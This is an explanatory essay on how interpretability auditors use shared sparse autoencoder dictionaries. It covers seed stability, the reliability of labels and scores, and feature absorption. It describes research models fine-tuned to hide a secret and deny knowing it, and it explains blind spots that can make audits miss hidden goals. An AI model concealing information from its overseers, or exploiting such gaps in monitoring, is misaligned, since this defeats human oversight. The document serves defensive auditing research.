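# Agreement and validity when interpretability auditors share one reference dictionary

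## What does it mean for auditors to share a dictionary?

An interpretability auditor examines the numbers a trained language model computes as it processes text, looking for signs of a property that the model's answers may not reveal, such as a hidden goal or concealed fact. These numbers are too many and too tangled to read directly, so auditors often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites them as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry has a plain-language label, which the auditor reads.

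Good dictionaries cost a lot to train, and teams that train their own end up with different ones, even when only the random starting weights differ. Many auditors therefore use the same fixed, published dictionary, called a *reference dictionary*. This makes their results easier to compare, but it also means they share the dictionary's omissions and wrong labels, so one flaw can lead every auditor to make the same mistake.

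### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activation*. Each layer reads from and adds to a running list called the residual stream, which is 3,584 numbers long in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 42 layers. A single number in this list rarely means much by itself. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) builds on several lines of evidence that much of this activity is a sum of a few meaningful directions at a time, drawn from a very large set. A *feature* is a property that the model represents, on this view with one of these directions. Researchers don't know in advance which directions are meaningful.

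An SAE learns a guess at them. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and produces a much longer list $f(x)$ that is almost all zeros:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, each number in $f(x)$ sets how much of the corresponding direction to add, and $b$ is a constant offset. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent*. Lieberum and colleagues use that word to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features it is supposed to find, which a latent may capture well, badly or not at all.

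The function $\sigma$ determines which latents are active. In JumpReLU, the type that Google DeepMind publishes, each latent has its own learned threshold. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero. An inactive latent therefore only means that the value stayed below the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns against equating an inactive latent with absent information.

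Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. *L0* is the average number of latents active on a token. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up latents, lists a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 41.

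The *residual*, $x - \hat{x}$, is whatever those 41 or so latents fail to reconstruct. It is unrelated to the residual stream, and no label covers it. Nothing in the loss rewards a latent for being meaningful. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether the SAE has recovered real structure is a separate question. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and their successors at Google repeated the sentence almost word for word a year later.

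### One audit, step by step

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a small audit in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to answer first-person questions as though the user were of one particular gender, while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then acted as the auditor and had to guess which gender the fine-tuned model assumed.

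The audit begins with a choice of model and layer. Cywiński and colleagues took activations from a middle layer because they assumed a model must represent a secret internally to act on it. They also chose only base models that already had published SAEs, so their choice of models depended partly on which dictionaries were available.

The prompts also differ between studies. One of their prompts asked the model, just between the two of them, what the user's gender was, and the model replied that it had no such information. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 models with deliberately implanted hidden behaviours. Its SAE tool instead runs 50 generic investigation prompts and reads layer 50.

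The encoder then turns each activation into a list of active latents. Dozens of latents are active on a typical token and some are active on nearly everything, so the auditor has to rank them. Cywiński and colleagues scored each latent as

$$\text{score} = (\text{mean activation on the chosen tokens}) \times \log(1/d)$$

where $d$ stands for how often the latent is active in general. A latent that is strong here and rare elsewhere comes out on top. Sheshadri and colleagues took the 50 strongest latents at every token, asked a language model whether the latents at each position shared a theme, and threw out positions that scored too low. Given the same dictionary and the same prompts, these two recipes can put different latents in front of the auditor.

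The auditor then reads the labels, which usually come from a language model that has looked at the texts that most activate each latent and described it. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, treat these labels as hypotheses to check against fresh examples, altered prompts and interventions, which seems right. On the scale that Lamsiyah and colleagues propose, the evidence for a label is weak if it consists only of hand-picked activating examples. It is moderate if the label predicts which unseen texts activate the latent and which do not, and stronger if the label also holds up against hard counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

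Some audits go further and intervene: the auditor turns a latent up or down and watches what the model does. The careful version of this edit changes the chosen entries of $f(x)$ to new values $f'$ and adds only the difference back:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(f' - f(x))$$

Swapping in only the edited reconstruction would also delete the residual, so the auditor could not tell which change caused the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is a prominent example of the intervention step. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. The paper reports ten latents that produced misaligned answers from GPT-4o when turned up, and reduced misalignment in misaligned versions of the model when turned down. This is good evidence that the edit has the effect, but weaker evidence that the unedited model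 reaches its behaviour by the same mechanism, a gap that Lamsiyah and colleagues stress.

The *verdict* comes last and is the auditor's conclusion that the model has or lacks a stated property. Gemma 3 4B had one guess, male or female. The investigator in AuditBench, also a language model, submits ten predictions and succeeds if any of them matches the implanted behaviour.

A reference dictionary settles some of this and leaves the rest open:

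| Step | What the dictionary fixes | What stays with the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Choose model and layer | The layers, sites, widths and L0 values on offer | Which of them to use, and the question to ask |
| Run prompts | Nothing | Everything |
| Read active latents | Which latents are active on a given activation, and how strongly | Which tokens to look at, how to rank the latents |
| Read labels | The wording, if auditors also share published labels | Whether to trust, test or rewrite it |
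| Intervene | The directions available for editing | Which latents to edit, how hard, and what counts as an effect |
| Give a verdict | Nothing directly | How much evidence is enough |

The row on labels matters because two auditors who load the same weights share the directions and thresholds even if they write their own descriptions, but if they also copy the descriptions from the same website, they share an interpretation. The row on intervention also leaves auditors many choices. For example, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reuses a published Gemma 2 9B dictionary to steer the model, and chooses the edit strength that yields the most misaligned answers while no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. That rule is sensible, but a team with a stricter cap could report a smaller effect from the same latent.

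### The dictionaries auditors already share

Reference dictionaries are in common use, and the Gemma Scope family is the best documented. Google DeepMind released the first *Gemma Scope* in 2024 because training a full set of SAEs cost more than most outside researchers could afford. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. The two smaller models have SAEs at three sites per layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the other main component of a layer), and the residual stream after both. SAE widths (the number of latents) range from about 16,000 to about a million. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels at each site. The developers report that the work took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

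Most of these dictionaries are trained on base models, which have had no chat training, but an auditor usually cares about the chat model or something built on it. To test whether the dictionaries transfer, Lieberum and colleagues replaced a chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstructions. This worsened the model's predictions only slightly more than using a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The base dictionary did less well when judged by how much of the raw activation it reconstructed. They guessed that chat training mostly reweights old features and adds some new ones that have little influence on the next token. Those new features may matter a good deal to an auditor looking for something that fine-tuning introduced.

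The current suite, *Gemma Scope 2*, was released on 19 December 2025. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), *Gemma Scope 2*, describes SAEs for all layers of Gemma 3 at 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, again at three sites, with a fine-tuned dictionary for every chat version. Every layer has SAEs of about 16,000 and about 260,000 latents, each at a low and a high L0 target. Four layers spread through each model's depth have more combinations of size and L0 target, with up to a million latents on the residual stream and L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the work required storing about 110 petabytes of data and lists auditing and debugging AI agents among the intended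 uses. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the same team says it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but hopes others will still find the suite useful as a tool.

With so many SAEs for one layer, auditors need a default. In Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the model card for one part of the 2024 release, the default is the "canonical" SAE, defined as the one whose average L0 is closest to 100. Google expected this choice to be "reasonably useful for most tasks". The developers had a spread of L0 values to choose from because they had trained SAEs at a range of values of $\lambda$, and 100 is a round number. The label applies to a layer and a width together, so one layer can have several canonical SAEs of different sizes, and they cannot all be complete lists of the model's features. Lieberum and colleagues say that SAEs entirely miss some features that wider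 SAEs capture.

Google's model card for the newer suite, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, recommends a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60. The default has dropped by roughly half in a little over a year, which would be odd if it were a fact about the model rather than a rule of thumb. The older term, "canonical", has become established in research practice. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses a canonical Gemma Scope SAE as the fixed object on which to test quality scores.

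Other groups share dictionaries too. AuditBench relies on SAEs from the company Goodfire. Wu and Che want to extend the sharing from auditors to models. They train one dictionary jointly on several models, interpret it once, and connect each new model by fitting only a new decoder, so that auditors don't have to work out again what each latent responds to and what it means for every release.

### Agreement and validity

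*Agreement* is how often two auditors reach the same verdict. If nine auditors out of ten conclude that a model has no hidden goal and one concludes that it has, 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 80%. *Validity* is whether a verdict is true of the model. Researchers can easily compute agreement from the auditors' reports alone, but to measure validity they need some access to the truth, which is why they build models with implanted secrets. Auditors can agree completely and still be wrong, as when all ten conclude that a model has no hidden goal but it does have one.

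Chanin makes the same distinction for the scores that researchers use to grade SAEs. He ran each score five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the random seed, and the average result of the automated label test varied by just 0.5%. But he pointed out that an arbitrary function of the latents would also give repeatable numbers. To find out whether a score measured anything real, he had to build artificial activations from a known list of 16,384 directions. He could not include the label test, because artificial directions have no meaning that words could describe.

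The value of a second audit also depends on whether it repeats or reproduces the first. To *repeat* an analysis is to run it again on the same dictionary, which can expose a bug, a lucky choice of prompts or a careless reading of a label. To *reproduce* it is to train a new dictionary on the same model and see whether the conclusion holds. This tests the dictionary itself, though a latent that recurs in every training run may still have the wrong label. Reproduction also takes far more computing resources. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store activations for eight billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained from additional random seeds, but only at the four selected layers and for a single combination of width and L0. For most published dictionaries, a second auditor is therefore likely to repeat the analysis rather than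 reproduce it.

Suppose ten auditors use the same canonical SAE and look up its latents' labels on the same website, but each writes their own prompts and ranks the latents in their own way. All ten report that the model has no hidden goal. How much have they learned about the model, and how much only about the dictionary?

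## Which disagreements does a shared dictionary remove, and which remain?

If the ten auditors had each trained their own dictionary, some of their disagreements might have come only from using different seeds. The auditors would learn something about their tools from these disagreements, but very little about the model. The strongest argument for a reference dictionary is that it removes this kind of disagreement completely, and researchers have measured how much of it there is.

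### Two training runs, two sets of latents

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latent values at each token and sets the rest to zero. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, over the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

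Comparing two dictionaries takes some care, because latents come in no particular order. If someone shuffled the entries of a dictionary, it would reconstruct every activation exactly as before, but latent 500 would now be something else. Paulo and Belrose therefore looked for the best one-to-one pairing between the two sets. They scored each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and used a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing $P$ with the highest total:

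$$P_{\text{dec}} = \arg\max_{P} \sum_i \cos\big(d_i,\; d'_{P(i)}\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the first SAE, and $d'_{P(i)}$ is the decoder direction of its partner in the second. They then computed another pairing from the encoder vectors, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

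A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, explained that this threshold excludes over 99% of the latents on which the two pairings disagree. The similarities also fell into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs, so it was natural to set the threshold between them.

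Two of the Pythia dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Taking each latent's nearest neighbour gave almost the same fraction, so the strict pairing rule does not explain the mismatch. Later work still reports both kinds of count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, gives the strict measure and a looser one, the share of latents whose closest decoder match exceeds 0.7.

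Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell as they added latents to the SAE or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied $k$, the number of latents active at once, and trained SAEs with three seeds at each setting on a still smaller Pythia model. They counted a latent as stable if it had a close decoder match in both other runs. About 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but only 3% at $k = 256$. Many latents at $k = 256$ were almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

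Architecture also affects how much SAEs trained from different seeds overlap. In Paulo and Belrose's tests on GPT-2, older SAEs, which limit activity by penalising the total size of the active values (an L1 penalty), overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small L1 SAEs had found over 90% of latents shared. Seed dependence therefore varies among SAEs, and wider dictionaries and newer designs seem to make it worse.

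The 30% figure may not hold for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which use JumpReLU. Paulo and Belrose did not test JumpReLU, although EleutherAI expected very similar results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the original Gemma Scope from the same seed, so comparing those SAEs can't show how much the choice of seed mattered. Both seed studies gave every run the same text in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think probably makes dictionaries easier to match. If so, when two auditors collect their own training text, their dictionaries might overlap even less.

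Two auditors who use different dictionaries can cite different evidence about the same model. In Paulo and Belrose's first dictionary, latent 12314 responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Using its label, a language model sorted texts into activating and non-activating ones with 86.5% accuracy. The latent's best match in the second dictionary has a similarity of only 0.10 and responds to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to illustrate a large mismatch, but they also report that a significant fraction of the latents found in only one dictionary had good labels. If an auditor cited latent 12314, a colleague with the second dictionary would have no corresponding latent to check.

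The colleague might still reach the same verdict, because the language model is the same and several latents in the second dictionary could together represent what one latent represents in the first. Paulo and Belrose compared latents, not verdicts, so a 30% overlap does not mean that auditors would agree 30% of the time. Some latents also recur across seeds much more reliably than others, so *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines stability for each latent as the probability that it reappears in an independently trained SAE.

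### When would independent trainings agree?

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which has many low points of roughly similar quality. The random start affects which one a run reaches. If training could be changed so that every run ended in nearly the same place, auditors could train separately and still compare their findings. Statisticians call a model with this property *identifiable*.

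Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give a definition for SAEs. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, with encoders $f$ and $f'$. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering of the latents, $\Pi$, which may also flip their signs, satisfies

$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\rVert_2 \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert W_{\text{dec}} - W'_{\text{dec}}\,\Pi^{\top}\rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

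for almost every activation $x$, with both errors $\epsilon$ small. The first condition requires the same latents to be active at the same strengths, and the second requires the same directions. Neither mentions the model's true features, so researchers can test identifiability without knowing them. It also follows that an identifiable SAE could return the same wrong dictionary every time.

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some uses. They argue that if two SAEs point to different mechanisms for the same behaviour, those mechanisms can't both be right. Paulo and Belrose take the milder view that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up activations, and that two different dictionaries may both be useful. Which view applies depends on what the auditor claims. An auditor whose verdict names a particular latent as the mechanism needs something like identifiability,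 while one who only uses latents as leads and then tests the model's behaviour directly needs much less.

The two conditions are separate because agreeing on the directions does not guarantee agreement on which latents are active. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary of four directions in one plane. The first two are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the other two point along $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, scaled to length 1. The point $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first two directions, but it is also about 0.745 times the sum of the other two. Both sums use two latents and reconstruct the point perfectly. Two encoders could therefore use identical directions and reconstruct equally well, yet give auditors different latents to read.

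They identify three obstacles to identifiability in ordinary TopK SAEs and make one change for each:

1. A TopK SAE allows only positive values, so it often spends two latents on a direction and its opposite. The new version allows negative values and keeps the $k$ largest in absolute size.
2. Latents that are active together may point in similar directions, as in the example above. An added penalty pushes such directions towards right angles. Checking every possible combination of latents would be hopeless, so the penalty covers only combinations that the encoder ranks highly on real data.
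3. The usual encoder does one multiplication and then discards the small values, which may be too simple to find the best combination. The replacement refines its answer over five steps.

They also prove that two SAEs must nearly match if both reconstruct well, their co-active directions are close enough to perpendicular, and the data contain a rich enough mix of latents. After the paper was accepted, they checked the proof by computer, found that one assumption about the data was too weak, and strengthened it.

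On artificial data built from 4,096 known directions, the three changes together worked almost perfectly. The overlap of active latents, meaning the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either, rose from 0.11 to 0.997. Results on real activations from Pythia 160M were more mixed:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
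| Ordinary TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With negative values and penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With all three changes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Each SAE had 40 latents active at a time, so an overlap of 0.398 means that two runs shared roughly 23 of them, and 0.631 means roughly 31. The two versions with higher overlap than the ordinary SAE reconstructed slightly worse. The version with the best reconstruction was the least stable on both measures in the table, though it did better than the ordinary SAE on another measure, the distance between the two lists of activation values. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck before it reaches the best solution. Their dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, far fewer than the smallest in Gemma Scope.

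This is progress, but an auditor still can't rely on a new training run to reproduce a colleague's dictionary. For now, two auditors can reliably get the same latents only by using the same dictionary file.

### What auditors gain from a fixed dictionary

Sharing that file has several benefits:

1. Other people can rerun an analysis. With the same model, prompts and dictionary, they should see the same latents active at the same strengths, and any difference points to a mistake or a changed setting.
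2. A latent number means the same thing to everyone. In Paulo and Belrose's two dictionaries, adverbs such as "often" activate latent 1817 in one and latent 66 in the other. Translating between dictionaries is slow, and for many latents there is no translation. EleutherAI needed eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory to match two dictionaries of 131,000 latents.
3. Labels and corrections accumulate. An auditor who discovers that a label is too broad can correct it for everyone who uses the dictionary later. Notes on a private dictionary are of little use to anyone else.
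4. One group pays for the training. Nelson and colleagues needed only four or five hours for each of their small SAEs, but sharing lets people audit with a suite the size of Gemma Scope that they could not have trained themselves.
5. Auditors can trace a disputed finding to its source. If two of them reach opposite verdicts, they can check whether they looked at the same tokens, ranked the same latents highly and read the same labels, and find the step where they parted. With two dictionaries, they might not get past the first latent.

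The fifth seems the most valuable for auditing because it turns conflicting verdicts into a question that someone can answer. But all five depend on sharing the whole dictionary. As the four directions in a plane show, auditors need the same encoder, including its thresholds, as well as the same decoder. They also need to name the exact layer, site, width and L0.

### Similar labels, unstable scores

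Auditors who share the same latents still have to work out what they mean. If they use a language model to write their own labels, they usually have a second model score each label by using it to predict where the latent is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) tests how much the scores depend on choices in this pipeline.

They worked with SAEs on Pythia 160M and on Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and changed one thing at a time:

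- the corpus, or collection of text, that supplied the examples (four corpora, from general web pages to computer code)
- the random draw of examples from one corpus (five draws)
- the language model that wrote the label (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)

For comparison, they also scored three types of SAE with everything else held fixed. They used four scores. *Simulation* is the correlation between the activation strengths that a model predicts from the label and the real ones. *Detection* tests whether the model can tell activating texts from others. *Fuzzing* tests whether it can judge if the marked words in a text are the ones that fit the label. *Purity* measures whether the strongest activations occur only in texts that express the labelled concept. The detailed breakdown in their appendix divides the variance in the Pythia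 scores as follows:

| Score | Corpus | Random draw | Labelling model | Wording | Type of SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

The main text gives a higher figure, 59%, for the effect of the draw on simulation, but the draw is the largest source by either figure. On Apertus the type of SAE mattered more, but never accounted for more than 15%. These percentages compare the five sources with one another and leave out the differences between latents, which the scores are supposed to measure.

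A second statistic brings those differences in. The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within latents}}}$$

Within-latent variation is how much one latent's score changes from run to run. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if every latent keeps its score, and a common rule treats anything below 0.5 as poor. Detection scores stayed fairly reliable when the labelling model changed, with ICCs of 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus. Simulation scores changed little when the labels were reworded, with ICCs of 0.86 and 0.93. But with a new draw of examples from the same corpus, the ICC fell to 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and to slightly below zero for simulation.

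For latent 2208 on Pythia, five draws produced almost identical labels, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score stayed at 0.65 every time. Because the labels were so similar, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation in simulation scores to the texts used for scoring.

This is compatible with Chanin's result that the average score on an automated label test varied by only 0.5% between runs, because an average over many latents can stay stable while individual scores change. In van der Ben and colleagues' data, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, but the ten best-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another only about twice as much as expected by chance. For simulation scores, the overlap was slightly below chance.

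Some of this instability is probably easy to reduce. Van der Ben and colleagues scored detection on ten activating texts and ten others per latent, whereas Paulo and Belrose used a hundred of each, and larger samples should give steadier scores. Some of the effect of the corpus is also legitimate, since a latent that responds to legal language may really be harder to score on computer code. This is a weaker explanation for the unstable rankings between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general web text. The experiments used a single scoring model, one layer in each language model and at most a few hundred latents per test, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings.

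Auditors who share a dictionary but write their own labels will therefore often write similar descriptions but disagree about how good they are. An auditor who kept only latents with a simulation score above 0.5 would keep latent 2208 after one draw and drop it after another, so two auditors using the same dictionary could examine different shortlists. Publishing one set of labels and scores with the dictionary would remove this problem, but every auditor would then inherit any errors in them.

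### Prompts, thresholds and judgement

Auditors who share labels can still disagree because they choose their own prompts. A suspicious latent may activate when one auditor asks the model directly about a suspected secret but stay inactive when another asks only generic questions. Neither has misread the results, and they can resolve the disagreement by exchanging prompts.

Thresholds, such as how strong an activation must be to count or how many examples a label needs, are less visible. Van der Ben and colleagues called a latent active on Pythia if its activation ever exceeded 0.1, but they used 100 on Apertus because its activations run into the hundreds and thousands. When they required ten activating examples instead of one, the number of Apertus latents they could study fell by 51%. An auditor who required ten examples would have had nothing to report on about half of the latents examined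 by an auditor who required one.

Some disagreements would remain even if auditors shared all of these settings. For example, a latent labelled "withholding information" might be active on three prompts out of fifty. One auditor takes this as a sign of a hidden goal. Another notices that all three prompts mention secrets and thinks the latent is responding to that topic. They interpret the same numbers differently, and only a further test of the model could show who is right.

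Auditors could standardise much of this by agreeing on prompts, thresholds and a rule for reaching a verdict. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a modest version for label scores, in which researchers would state the corpus, how they chose the examples, the number of draws and the labelling model, and report at least one measure of stability. That seems worth doing, but they caution that passing a stability check doesn't guarantee that a score is valid.

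Sharing a dictionary removes the disagreement that came from auditors using different ones, but it does not show that the chosen dictionary was right. For example, the first of EleutherAI's two Pythia dictionaries has a latent for country names in Supreme Court citations, and the second has no close counterpart. Auditors would have agreed with one another equally well with either as the reference, but they would have had that latent only with the first.

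## What can a shared dictionary hide or mislabel?

Defects in a reference dictionary can lead an auditor to conclude that the model lacks a property it has (a false negative) or has a property it lacks (a false positive). Most of the defects below cause false negatives. The model represents something, but the latent that should respond to it doesn't activate or doesn't exist, and an auditor can easily take the lack of activation as a sign that the property is absent.

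### Why training favours absorption

*Absorption* happens when a general latent fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. A small example shows how this lowers the loss.

Suppose a model represents a general feature, "this text is about law", on 10% of tokens by adding a direction $g$ to the activation. On 2% of tokens it also represents a specific feature, "this text is about tax law", by adding a direction $s$. Tax law is law, so every activation that contains $s$ also contains $g$. Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. A faithful dictionary has one latent for $g$ and one for $s$. An absorbing dictionary has one latent for $g$ and one for the combined direction $g + s$:

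| Token | Share of tokens | Active in the faithful dictionary | Active in the absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 90% | None | None |
| Law, but not tax law | 8% | Law | Law |
| Tax law | 2% | Law and tax law | Tax law only |
| L0 from these two latents | | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the first term of the loss is zero for both. The second term is $0.02\lambda$ lower for the absorbing dictionary, so training favors that dictionary, even though its law latent fires on only 80% of the tokens about law.

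An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern. If the law latent's encoder vector is $g - s$, its value is 1 when the activation is $g$, and $1 - 1 = 0$ when the activation is $g + s$. Its decoder direction is still $g$, so an auditor who checked the direction would find nothing wrong. Every token that activates the latent is about law, so its activating examples would look fine too.

The same pressure exists under other sparsity rules, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove for two of them. If the two features have sizes $z_1$ and $z_2$, an L1 penalty charges the faithful dictionary for $z_1 + z_2$, while the absorbing one needs a single latent of size

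$$\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2} < z_1 + z_2$$

In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ places to reconstruct something else. Jin and colleagues attribute the problem to sparsity rules that consider one token at a time, so nothing requires the SAE to use the same latent for the same feature on every token. Their proof shows that these rules favor absorption among dictionaries that reconstruct equally well, but experiments are needed to measure how often it occurs in real dictionaries.

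In an audit, absorption causes false negatives on particular topics. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model recognises the legal side of a request, but all the prompts concern tax. The law latent does not activate, so the auditor concludes that the model does not recognise the legal issue. A colleague using the same dictionary and similar prompts would reach the same conclusion, and running more tax prompts would not reveal the error.

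Absorption can also mislead an auditor who intervenes. Turning down the tax-law latent removes $g$ as well as $s$. If the model's behaviour changes, the auditor may attribute the change to tax law when the general legal feature caused it.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024). To show that a latent had missed a case, they needed a property with a known answer, and they chose the first letter of a word. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, describe how the test works:

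1. Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter directly from the activation.
2. Find the main latents for each letter.
3. Look for words on which those latents stay silent although the probe still gets the letter right. The information is in the activation, but the expected latent has missed it.
4. Check whether another latent is active on that word and points in nearly the same direction as the probe. If so, count the case as absorption.

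A latent for words beginning with S might respond to most of them but miss "short" and "small", because each of these words has its own latent that also carries the first-letter information. Jin and colleagues report that the 2024 paper found this problem, called absorption, in hundreds of SAEs.

The original absorption test used ablation, deleting a latent's contribution and observing what changes. SAEBench, a public suite of tests for SAEs, instead measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. Gupte and colleagues consider this more consistent across layers. A lower score means less absorption.

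Auditors should be careful with this score because it only covers spelling. They have no comparable answer key for "is concealing something", and a dictionary that handles first letters well may still have gaps in its latents for deception. The average also hides differences between letters. In one of Jin and colleagues' dictionaries, rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, and more common letters tended to have somewhat higher rates, so auditors shouldn't assume that absorption only affects rare features.

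### Can better training prevent it?

Two remedies from 2026 change what the SAE learns. Jin and colleagues add a penalty that looks across a whole batch of tokens. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and add

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j\rVert_2\big)$$

to the loss, with a weight that sets how much it counts. Here $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s values over the batch, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative. In the tax-law example, the faithful dictionary pays nothing because its directions are at right angles. The absorbing dictionary's directions, $g$ and $g + s$, have a similarity of about 0.71, so it pays half of the bracket. The bracket is larger too, at 0.483 times the square root of the batch size against 0.458.

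Their guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs of latents with absorption that they checked. The exceptions were mostly mild cases.

The C²R paper compares its method with three others, using SAEs with 65,536 latents trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Batch TopK keeps the largest values across a batch instead of a fixed number at each token. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. This makes a general latent less likely to stay inactive when a more specific one fires. OrtSAE penalises similar decoder directions. In the table below, the label score is the accuracy on a detection test. The output score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and 1 is perfect.

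| SAE | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Label score, Gemma | Output score, Gemma | Dead latents, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.931 | 0.962 | 0.06% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.930 | 0.962 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.931 | 0.963 | 0.90% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.10% |

C²R cut absorption on Gemma by about two thirds. Jin and colleagues report even lower absorption for Matryoshka SAEs on both of these models, yet they write that C²R consistently achieved the best absorption. C²R did beat Matryoshka on a third model, Qwen3 8B, but absorption there was low even for Batch TopK, at 0.007. Elsewhere they restrict the claim to methods that preserve reconstruction, a group that excludes Matryoshka. But Matryoshka's output score is only 0.003 lower, and an auditor worried about silent latents might gladly accept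 that.

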